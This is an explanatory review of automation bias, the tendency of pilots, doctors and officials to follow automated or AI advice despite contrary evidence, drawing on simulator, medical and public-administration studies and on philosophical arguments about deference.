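# Automation bias in the use of AI by individuals, institutions and societies

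## What is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite available evidence to the contrary. Psychologists who studied aircraft cockpits coined the term in the 1990s, and it has since been applied to hospitals, government offices and the everyday use of chatbots.

Automation bias arises mostly in decision support, where a system gives advice and a person formally makes the decision. For example, a flight computer proposes a route and the pilot accepts it, or software marks a spot on a scan and the radiologist decides whether it is a tumour. Human oversight is a broader term for any arrangement in which a person is responsible for checking, correcting or stopping an automated system, including one that otherwise acts by itself. Both rely on the person to catch the system's mistakes.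 If the person follows the system whenever it is wrong, they catch none of its mistakes, even if they have the formal authority to overrule it.

### The engine-fire study

The standard example of automation bias comes from a flight simulator. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared crews who used a paper checklist with crews who used one of two electronic versions. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), the automated checklist wrongly directed pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them followed it even though other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Only 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

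The 25% shut down the wrong engine without any automated advice, so some of the errors in the automated group would probably have happened anyway. Only the difference between the two groups' error rates can be attributed to automation.

That gap may rest on very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center in which twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine four-leg trip, also with two electronic checklists and a paper one. The overlap in authors, equipment and dates suggests that the engine-fire results come from the same flights. If they do, and if the crews were spread evenly, four crews used each checklist, and 75% against 25% means three crews against one. If four of those eight crews were going to err whichever checklist they had, chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided against the electronic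 version about one time in four. The engine-fire study is a good illustration of automation bias but, on its own, weak evidence for how common it is.

Mosier and her co-authors also drew a broader conclusion than most retellings suggest. After comparing crews who worked from the checklist with crews who worked from memory, they concluded that both memory and an electronic checklist can make a procedure too automatic, so that crews gather less information. With the electronic version, crews may rely on the state of the aircraft as the checklist shows it and stop looking at the aircraft's own instruments.

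### Errors of commission and omission

An error of commission is acting on wrong automated advice, such as shutting down a healthy engine because a checklist pointed to it. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of an aircraft on autopilot that drifts from its assigned altitude. No alert sounds and the pilot does nothing, although the altimeter reading plainly doesn't match the flight plan. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a similar failure on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

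*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced these events and showed what to do. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

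Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, who watched the instruments themselves. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, against 83.68 for students without it. They did better on the many events where the aid worked, but much worse on the few where it failed. The participants were undergraduates pressing buttons for course credit, so the results can't be used to estimate error rates in cockpits. But the experiment does show why automation bias is hard to deal with, because taking the aid away would have removed the new errors but lowered the overall score.

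### Why contradicting evidence must be available

In Skitka's experiment, the right answer was always somewhere on the screen. The design needed this because a person who follows wrong advice with no means of knowing that it is wrong has only been unlucky, and the fault lies with the system. If automation bias did not require that the person had access to evidence against the advice, every system failure would count, in hindsight, as the user's failing.

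Jovchevski and colleagues define automation bias so that it can occur only when contradicting evidence is present. If two pilots follow the same faulty navigation instruction to the same wrong place, the one whose flight instruments visibly disagreed with the instruction may have shown automation bias, while the one who had nothing to contradict it did not. This condition is also useful in research because researchers can check whether people looked at the conflicting information before they acted.

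Asking people afterwards is a less reliable way to detect automation bias. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that pilots in later simulations who had shut down an engine after a false fire alarm "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire, none of which had been present. The pilots were presumably sincere, so people can follow a false alarm and later believe that they checked it.

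Evidence is also "available" only if the operator has a reasonable chance to check it. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that an operator with an unreasonable workload does not show automation bias, even if contradicting evidence was there. They apply this to Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to generate lists of potential targets. According to the reports they cite, analysts frequently approved targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes after a few seconds. Other writers have called this automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that if the analysts had no time to verify anything, this should be described as wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. That seems correct for the individual analyst. But it also means that the more thoroughly an organisation prevents its staff from checking, the less its errors count as automation bias, which makes the term awkward to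 apply to organisations.

### Neighbouring terms

In research on automation, complacency means monitoring a system poorly because it usually works. A complacent operator may never make an error if the system never fails. Automation bias occurs when an operator makes a decision, or fails to make one, contrary to the evidence. The two overlap most in errors of omission, where a person who has stopped watching also fails to act. Automation bias can also occur without complacency, as when an operator reads a gauge that contradicts the automated system but follows the system anyway.

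Algorithmic bias is a skew in a system's outputs, such as a risk score that runs too high for people from one neighbourhood. Automation bias is a tendency in the person who reads the score. A system without skew can still make random mistakes that its users accept, and a skewed system does less damage if its users catch the skew. The combination is harmful because an official who follows a skewed score makes a skewed decision.

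Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues point to experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm err later discounted its advice, even though it demonstrably outperformed them. People can therefore trust machines too little as well as too much, and a remedy for over-reliance that makes them suspicious of everything may just replace one error with the other.

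An older vocabulary covers both directions. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into four:

- *Use* is the voluntary switching on or off of automation by its operators.
- *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Automation bias belongs here.
- *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation.
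- *Abuse* is the work of designers and managers: they automate functions without due regard for what this does to human performance.

Disuse commonly starts with false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. A hypothetical detector might catch 99% of faults and give a false alarm on 1% of fault-free flights. If one flight in 10,000 has a fault, only about one alarm in a hundred is real, and a crew that learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to its experience. Disuse can also have other causes. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

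Abuse differs from misuse and disuse because the operator does not commit it. Parasuraman and Riley observe that under abuse the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation, because engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the remaining tasks, often just monitoring. They add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Automation researchers therefore had a word for failures above the operator's level more than twenty-five years ago, and they kept it separate from automation bias.

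### From cockpits to chatbots

The idea of automation bias started in the cockpit, where automation had changed what pilots paid attention to. Early pilots flew by what they could see and feel, and Mosier notes that airmail pilots often followed railway tracks. As cockpits gained autopilots, warning systems and electronic displays, pilots came to spend most of their time on information inside the aircraft. The displays were very reliable, but flying safely increasingly meant noticing when one of them did not match the others.

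Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, wrote of a "possible" automation bias. Two years later Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, called it recently documented and gave the definition that many later researchers have used: errors of omission and commission that result from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so this definition includes a theory of why the errors happen, which other researchers dispute.

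The same group never thought the problem was limited to aircraft. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) expected air traffic controllers to have decision aids soon, and Skitka's report mentions nuclear power plants and medical diagnosis. Medicine later became another main field for the research. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong advice from a decision-support system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. They also cite a 2017 review that found automation bias in people who had only one task to do, whereas earlier work had mostly explained the bias by the divided attention of someone who is flying, navigating and talking on the radio at once.

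When public offices began to rely on automated systems, the person making the error was no longer among those it harmed. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine is on board the plane, but when an official accepts a wrong fraud flag, someone else loses their benefits and may never learn that software was involved. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists innocent bystanders among those whom automation bias has already harmed, in cases that range from false legal accusations to death.

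Chatbots also make the concept less precise. Jovchevski and colleagues list them among the systems that people now consult for information, guidance and help with procedures. A pilot can check a cockpit warning about an engine against gauges on the same panel, but a chatbot's answer may concern any subject, and the evidence against it may be in a library, in a colleague's memory or three searches away. Whether that evidence was "available" to the user is therefore a matter of degree, and so is whether the user was biased.

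All of these extensions keep the original picture of one person, one system and some evidence that the person could have consulted. A government agency fits this picture less easily. It may have a thousand caseworkers, software that another department bought, a target for cases closed per day, and a paper file that would expose the software's mistake if anyone had time to open it. On the narrow account, automation bias is an error in how an individual user handles evidence, so most of this agency's problems need another name. On the broad account, which the researcher Stefan Strauß has developed as "deep automation bias", the term also covers conditions in the system, the organisation and society that prevent scrutiny. The question is whether a concept made for one operator and one instrument can describe an institution or a whole society and still refer to anything definite.

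## Why do people over-rely on automated advice, and when is it a mistake?

Psychologists have two main explanations for automation bias. One is that people use an automated output as a shortcut because checking it takes effort. The other is that they trust the system more than its record justifies. If effort is the problem, putting contrary evidence in plain view should help, but people who trust the system too much may see that evidence and follow the system anyway.

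Following an automated system's advice is not always a mistake, because nobody can check everything and some systems are more accurate than the people who use them.

### Saving effort and trusting too much

Mosier and Skitka explained over-reliance on automated advice with an older idea from psychology, that people are "cognitive misers" who spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can. An automated recommendation is ready-made and usually right, so a cognitive miser stops gathering information once it appears. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka and her co-authors argued in 2000 that the bias came from such limits on attention and thought rather than from a belief that computers have special authority.

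The best-known version of the trust explanation comes from Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias together and traced both to overtrust, or trusting a system beyond its actual capabilities. Their theory also relies heavily on attention, so the trust and attention explanations overlap.

Some experiments show that people expect a lot from machines before seeing them work. In a 2002 experiment cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to predict how well an automated aid and a human assistant would do. Most expected the automated aid to do far better. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes increased participants' trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. In an older experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, 84 college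 students rated advice as more objective and rational when they thought it came from a computer rather than a person, although the reasoning was identical.

The effort explanation is harder to test, because a person who trusts a system also has less reason to check it. Students in Skitka's flight simulation who followed the aid when it contradicted a gauge they knew to be reliable probably hadn't looked at the gauge. Their error would be the same whether they skipped the gauge to save effort or because they trusted the aid.

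In Skitka's 2000 study, people who believed that computers make better decisions were only slightly more likely to follow wrong advice. In an earlier study of hers, where all the relevant information was easy to see, the same belief strongly predicted compliance. Skitka and her colleagues concluded that beliefs about computers matter less, and effort matters more, when people have to look for the evidence. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing correlations from two different experiments.

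An experiment with medical students casts some doubt on the simple explanation that people over-rely on automated advice to avoid the effort of checking it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 students near the end of their degrees prescribe medicines using software that gave alerts about dangerous prescriptions. The students could open a reliable drug reference from each alert, and they had been told always to double-check because the alerts were occasionally wrong. False alerts still led them to withhold a safe medicine in 64% of cases, compared with 7% when there were no alerts.

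Lyell and colleagues also varied how complicated the patient's case was and whether a second task interrupted the student. Neither made a significant difference, although people with more to think about should check less if they rely on automated advice to save effort. However, looking up one medicine may take about as long in a complicated case as in a simple one, so the experiment may have hardly changed how much effort a check took. Some students may also have withheld the medicine because the alert made that look like the safe choice.

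### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. Drawing on earlier reviews, they name mental overload and trust as the most important causes of automation bias. Overload keeps people from checking, and people place more undue trust in a system when it is harder to confirm that it is working properly. However, they use "complacency" and "automation bias" interchangeably, so some of these factors may affect how well people monitor a system more than how they decide.

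A system's good record also discourages checking. Suppose a system makes one mistake in 1,000 cases and an official handles 20 cases a day. An official who checks every case will find a mistake about once every ten weeks, and the other 999 checks will feel like a waste of time. Greater accuracy can therefore make automation bias more likely, because people are less prepared for the mistakes that remain. A visible failure, especially the first, makes people more likely to check.

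Whether accountability reduces automation bias depends on what people are accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in Skitka's 2000 study, participants who had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of both omission and commission than those who had to answer only for the tracking task or for nothing. An employee judged on speed, for example, may therefore have no more reason to catch the system's mistakes than one who isn't judged at all.

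Parasuraman and Manzey found more automation bias with systems that recommend a specific action than with systems that only help with the analysis. A pilot who is told "engine 2 is getting hotter" still has to think about what is wrong, while "shut down engine 2" leaves nothing to work out. Bias also tends to be higher when users can't see the system's confidence level for each case.

People who are confident in their own decisions rely less on outside support, but their confidence protects them mainly against advice they disagree with. Romeo and Conti point to evidence that confident people who know little about AI can over-rely on a system that confirms what they already think.

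### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues use the two explanations to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows the system without looking at contrary evidence that is within reach, such as a pilot who obeys a false warning without checking the gauge. In strong automation bias, the person has looked at the evidence and follows the system anyway, as when the pilot reads the gauge but still obeys the warning.

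They regard weak bias in high-stakes work as negligence, because the person should have looked. Strong bias involves epistemic deference, which means accepting another source's verdict instead of weighing the evidence oneself.

It is less clear how often strong bias happens. Jovchevski and colleagues rely partly on an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. The experts made 560 estimates with AI advice and switched from their own view to the AI's in 67 of them. Switching improved 29 estimates and worsened 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias, which is about 7% of the 560 estimates.

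This count depends on hindsight. When the experts changed their minds, they didn't know whether the AI was right. The split of 38 to 29 is also close to what 67 coin tosses would give. The result suggests that changing their minds didn't help these experts overall, but it doesn't show that any particular change was unreasonable at the time.

Klingbeil and colleagues found better evidence in a 2024 trust game. Participants judged from another player's past choices whether that player would cooperate, then received advice that the experimenters labelled as coming from either an AI or an expert. Among participants who thought the other player very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated when they got no advice, and 44% did so when an "AI" advised them to. Advice from an "expert" had no significant effect. These participants had already reached a judgment, so saving effort doesn't easily explain why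 they dropped it.

### When does checking pay?

Weak bias is a mistake only if the person should have checked. That depends on what a check costs and what it is likely to achieve. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the mistake, L the loss if the mistake goes through, and c the cost of checking. Checking pays when:

p × d × L > c

Suppose an official receives automated recommendations on benefit claims. In this invented example, a wrong decision costs €5,000, and a check takes €30 worth of the official's time and catches 80% of mistakes. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, a check saves €80 on average, so the official should check every claim. If it is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a check saves €20 on average, less than the €30 it costs, so the official should accept the recommendations without checking. The break-even error rate is 0.75%.

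This assumes that the official can't tell one claim from another. Suppose instead that a warning sign, such as the same income appearing twice in the file, is present in 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. At an error rate of 0.5%, 10,000 claims include 50 wrong outputs, of which 30 have the sign, and 9,950 right outputs, of which about 498 have it. An output with the sign therefore has a 30 in 528 chance of being wrong, or about 5.7%. Checking one of these claims saves about €227 on average, far more than the check costs.

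The official can then choose between three policies for the 10,000 claims:

| Policy | Cost of checking | Mistakes caught | Loss avoided | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check nothing | €0 | 0 | €0 | €0 |
| Check everything | €300,000 | 40 | €200,000 | −€100,000 |
| Check claims with the warning sign | about €15,800 | 24 | €120,000 | about €104,200 |

So an official can reasonably skip the full check on an ordinary claim, but never looking for the warning sign is a mistake. Looking takes some effort too, but in this example it is worth doing on every claim if it costs less than about €10 each time.

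The rule is harder to apply in practice. People who stop checking also stop finding out how often the system is wrong, so their estimate of p can stay too low for years. The claimant may also bear most of the loss from an error, so an official who considers only their own time and losses will check too little, even if they reason well about the system. Accountability can correct this by making the claimant's loss matter to the official.

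### Is it wrong to defer after seeing the evidence?

The checking rule doesn't apply to strong bias, because the person has already seen the contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deferring at this point undermines the person's autonomy, which roughly means acting on one's own beliefs and reasons.

Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a radiologist whose software classes a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist notices two well-known warning signs, the nodule's irregular, spiky edges and the patient's significant history of smoking, and concludes that the nodule is probably not benign. The radiologist discharges the patient anyway, because the software seems the higher authority. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this decision isn't autonomous because it conflicts with the radiologist's own belief. They accept that the argument doesn't cover a radiologist who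 is unsure and trusts the software more, since that person is acting on their own belief.

A radiologist who feels confident that a nodule is malignant, but defers to software that calls it benign, is not necessarily inconsistent. The radiologist may also believe that the software is right more often about nodules like this one, and may therefore conclude that the nodule is benign. The inconsistency arises only if the radiologist still thinks the nodule is dangerous after taking the software's verdict into account, and discharges the patient anyway. That could happen if, for instance, the radiologist is afraid of the consequences of overruling the software, but then the problem is fear rather than overtrust.

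Jovchevski and colleagues have a second argument about people who never lower their trust, however often the system fails. They accept that one mistake needn't change anyone's overall view of a system, but they think that past some threshold, continued deference suggests that the person is no longer properly using their ability to revise beliefs. This seems right, although the number of mistakes alone can't set the threshold. Someone who knows that a system is wrong in 2% of cases should expect 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Trust should fall when mistakes are more frequent than expected or keep turning up in one kind of case.

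A third argument is that staff may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide when their employer demands a written justification for every departure from the system and they lose skills they no longer practise. This is the most convincing of the three arguments, because the loss is real and they didn't choose it. But it is mainly a criticism of the employer, since deferring is a symptom of these working conditions. A radiologist who defers once for good reasons doesn't lose the sense of being entitled to decide.

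In the debate over autonomous weapons, some philosophers hold that a human must make the decision to kill, because a machine can't appreciate the worth of the person it kills. Jovchevski and colleagues extend this moral argument to other decisions with grave consequences. They argue that the person in charge must be able to justify the decision by the facts of the particular case, and that it isn't enough that the system is usually right. They think a mistake someone makes by deferring to a machine is more troubling than the same mistake made by a machine with full authority to decide.

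This argument is persuasive when a decision is partly about values, such as whether the risk to civilians makes an attack unacceptable, because a system's record of accuracy doesn't settle that. It is less persuasive when the question is factual. Doctors rely on blood tests because the laboratory has a good record, and this doesn't wrong their patients. If a doctor overrules a more accurate system and misses a tumour, the patient has good reason to complain that the doctor preferred their own judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues themselves accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people can't verify in a reasonable time.

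### The case for following a more reliable judge

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known argument for deference in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He was writing mainly about political and legal authority, but the argument applies more widely. Roughly, an authority is legitimate for you if you would act better on the reasons that apply to you by following it than by deciding for yourself. Its directive should then replace your own weighing of those reasons. If you treated it as just one more reason, you would sometimes overrule it, and you are wrong more often than it is.

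Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, a person does so 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two will disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the system will be right in about 77% of those disagreements. A person who always follows the system will be right 95% of the time. If the person instead overrules it in half of the disagreements, based on hunches that carry no information, they will be right only 90% of the time.

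Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) applies Raz's argument to belief. It argues that if a person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out themselves, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons. Zagzebski thinks this is compatible with autonomy, because the person still judges for themselves whom to trust. If she is right, the radiologist who defers for good reasons is still autonomous.

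Critics reply that people should weigh all their evidence, including the authority's verdict. Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), argues that someone who has set aside all their own reasons cannot tell when an authority says something outrageous. She thinks we should treat experts as advisers, whose word can count for a great deal without replacing everything else we know.

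Raz's argument about error rates assumes that the person has no other relevant information. With more information, the person can do better than the system alone. In the example above, a person who disagrees with the system has only a 23% chance of being right. Suppose the output also has a warning sign like the one in the benefits example, which is twelve times as common in wrong outputs as in right ones, and that the sign appears independently of the person's own answer. The person's chance of being right then rises to about 78%, so they should overrule the system.

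Raz also recognised that you can spot some mistakes without redoing the work. If exactly one number in a long sum has a decimal part and the total is a whole number, the total must be wrong. You can reject that answer even if you accept that the person who worked it out is better at arithmetic than you are.

The same reasoning explains an example that Jovchevski and colleagues use to defend the idea of strong bias. A loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income can repay a loan. A scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contain too few people with this kind of income, but follows the system because it has generally been accurate. This is a mistake, despite the officer's low confidence, because the officer has ignored a specific reason for doubt. The system's general accuracy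 is a poor guide to a case that its data barely cover. We can conclude that deferring was a mistake without deciding whether the officer was autonomous.

### Overriding a more accurate system

The strongest case for reliance is that people who override a more accurate system can add more errors than they remove. The checking rule above leaves this out, because it assumes that a check never turns a right output into a wrong one. Let f be the chance that a check does so, and suppose that the loss is the same. Checking then pays only when:

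p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × L

In the benefits example with a 2% error rate, a check prevents €80 of losses on average. If the official wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs, those mistakes add €49 to the €30 cost of the check, for a total of €79, so the check saves almost nothing. If the official wrongly changes 2%, the check costs €128 to save €80. As the system gets more accurate, there are fewer errors for the official to catch and more correct outputs for the official to change wrongly.

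The gap in accuracy can be very large. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that its diagnostic system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with access to reference materials diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. An earlier paper from the project, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes the set-up. The physician or the AI starts with a short summary of the case, and another AI model reveals further details and test results only when asked.

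If the errors of the AI and the physicians were independent, the AI would be right and a physician wrong in about 53% of the hard cases, and the reverse would be true in about 6%. A physician who overruled the AI whenever they disagreed would therefore lose about nine correct diagnoses for each one gained. The cases the AI gets wrong are probably hard for physicians too, which would make the ratio worse.

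But Microsoft's researchers compared the AI with physicians without showing physicians the AI's diagnosis and observing when they overruled it. Physicians don't override at random. They might do so mostly when they notice something the AI has missed, or mostly when the right diagnosis is surprising, in which case their overrides would do a lot of harm. The two accuracy scores are compatible with either possibility.

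The comparison has other limits. The physicians in it were internists and general practitioners, whereas in a real hospital specialists or teams would handle cases this hard (Park, 2026, in the Korean news report *Better than Doctors*). The test was also a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft has partnered with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study the system with real patients. To find out whether doctors should be free to overrule it, researchers would have to record each doctor's diagnosis before and after the doctor sees the AI's, and count how many overrides were right.

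## How strong is the effect among professionals and officials?

Experiments on professionals have produced very different figures. In one, radiologists' accuracy was up to 60 percentage points lower when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In another, pathologists who consulted an AI replaced a right answer with a wrong one in only about 7% of their assessments. Experiments on public decisions have found that people defer to an algorithm no more than to a human expert. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared different things.

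### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors from medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which covered how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions alongside ordinary medical resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. The other half received the suggestions unaltered.

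Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They looked at the possible diagnoses the doctor listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed suggestions 73.3%. The doctor's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

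These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because they include three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, and all the cases were about equally hard, the doctors scored about 62% on the three cases with errors, a loss of 23 points rather than 12. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among doctors who read a wrong suggestion was probably larger still.

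The trial shows that trained doctors can be misled, but not that training is useless. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that every participant had taken the course, so there were no untrained doctors to compare them with. The trial also had no group that worked without AI. The flawed suggestions may have made doctors worse than they would have been alone, or may only have denied them the help that the other group got. Only in the first case would doctors be better off without the tool.

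### Does experience protect people?

The best-known figures come from an older experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they thought came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

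When the suggestion was correct, all the radiologists did about equally well. The inexperienced ones rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly, the moderately experienced 81.3% and the very experienced 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience helped a lot in these cases, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

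Very experienced readers did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. In this study, nine people looked for aneurysms, or bulges in weakened arteries, on 20 brain scans, both with and without an AI that sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such cases as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 with the false mark. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones.

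The last result probably comes from only three people, since the three groups had nine readers in total. The task may also explain part of the difference. A radiologist can look directly at the spot an AI has marked on a scan, but a BI-RADS category is an overall judgment with no single spot to check. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check in this way, but presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

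In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians and trainees judged from medical records whether children had autism, with and without software that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a decision. When the software was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time. The reported percentages imply that trainees made only four of these decisions and got none right, while trained clinicians made six and got four right. Both groups were confident whether or not the software was right. The pattern fits the mammogram results, but ten decisions are too few to estimate the size of the difference.

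### When the system misses something

These experiments all tested errors of commission, but Sánchez also describes one on errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Some of the mammograms showed cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Readers typically found 71% of these cancers without the prompts, but only 39% with them.

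The students in Skitka's flight simulation had also missed more events when their aid gave no alert, and this experiment suggests that professionals can do the same in their own field. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors. But it also measured how the readers performed on the same images without the AI, and on the cancers the AI missed, they did worse with it than without it.

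### A working AI, and a much lower figure

The pathology experiment discussed earlier, in which 38 of 560 assessments went from right to wrong, comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). It used the errors of a working AI model, whereas researchers who plant errors decide how many there are and how plausible they look. The experts judged 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with the AI's estimate in front of them. An answer counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a common genetic test.

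The 7% figure is a share of all 560 assessments, not the chance that an expert follows bad advice. The 560 include cases where the AI was right and cases where the expert was wrong from the start, and neither could produce a change from a right answer to a wrong one under the influence of bad advice. The rate must have been higher among experts who began with the right answer and then saw a wrong one. But people who estimate the same image twice often give different numbers, so some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI.

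The AI also improved the experts' estimates overall. With no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7 with the AI. With a ten-second countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. The average error could fall even though more changes of mind were harmful than helpful, because most of the improvements didn't move an estimate across the 25% line.

Harmful changes were equally common with and without time pressure, with 19 in each condition. But in those cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. They also gave the AI's number more weight when they had to hurry.

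Rosbach and colleagues estimated that the experts' final answers weighted the AI's number at about 0.44 and their own earlier estimate at 0.55. They call this influence of a number someone has been shown "anchoring" and treat it as a form of bias. But they also cite work suggesting that a weight of about one half is generally rational when the advice is well-intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, and that people usually give advice a weight of only about 30%. By that standard, these experts relied on the AI about as much as they should have. Their mistake was to move towards its worse estimates too, though less strongly.

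### Doctors who gain nothing from a better adviser

An experiment that measures only how often people follow wrong advice can't detect how often they reject correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as well as conventional resources, and the other half had only conventional resources. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

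The doctors would therefore have done much better by copying GPT-4's answers. Algorithm aversion may explain why they didn't, but the trial didn't measure whether doctors rejected correct answers or never got them from the model. Goh and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and that some may have asked the model poor questions.

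People's trust in a system may also depend on what they see first. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Nourani and colleagues in which users who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. The order of correct and incorrect suggestions could therefore affect the result of any experiment that opens with a run of correct ones, as the mammogram experiment did.

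The trials by Qazi and Goh suggest that doctors can follow an AI when it is wrong and fail to benefit when it is right. If so, telling doctors to trust AI more or less in general won't help much, because they need to know which suggestions to doubt.

### Do people defer more to a machine than to a human?

None of the experiments described so far shows that people defer because the adviser is a machine. To test that, researchers have to give people the same advice under different labels. In one such experiment, cited by Sánchez, wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In the trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, by contrast, the "AI" label changed people's decisions but the "expert" label didn't. Physicians are used to asking colleagues for a second opinion, which may explain why the human label influenced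 them.

The main experiments on public decisions use the same comparison. According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023), evidence about automation bias in public administration emerged only recently. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants had to make a decision about school teachers, using a prediction of how well a teacher would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

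Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported no evidence of automation bias in three experiments. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the human expert in any of them. The first had 605 participants, the second 904, and the third 1,345 civil servants.

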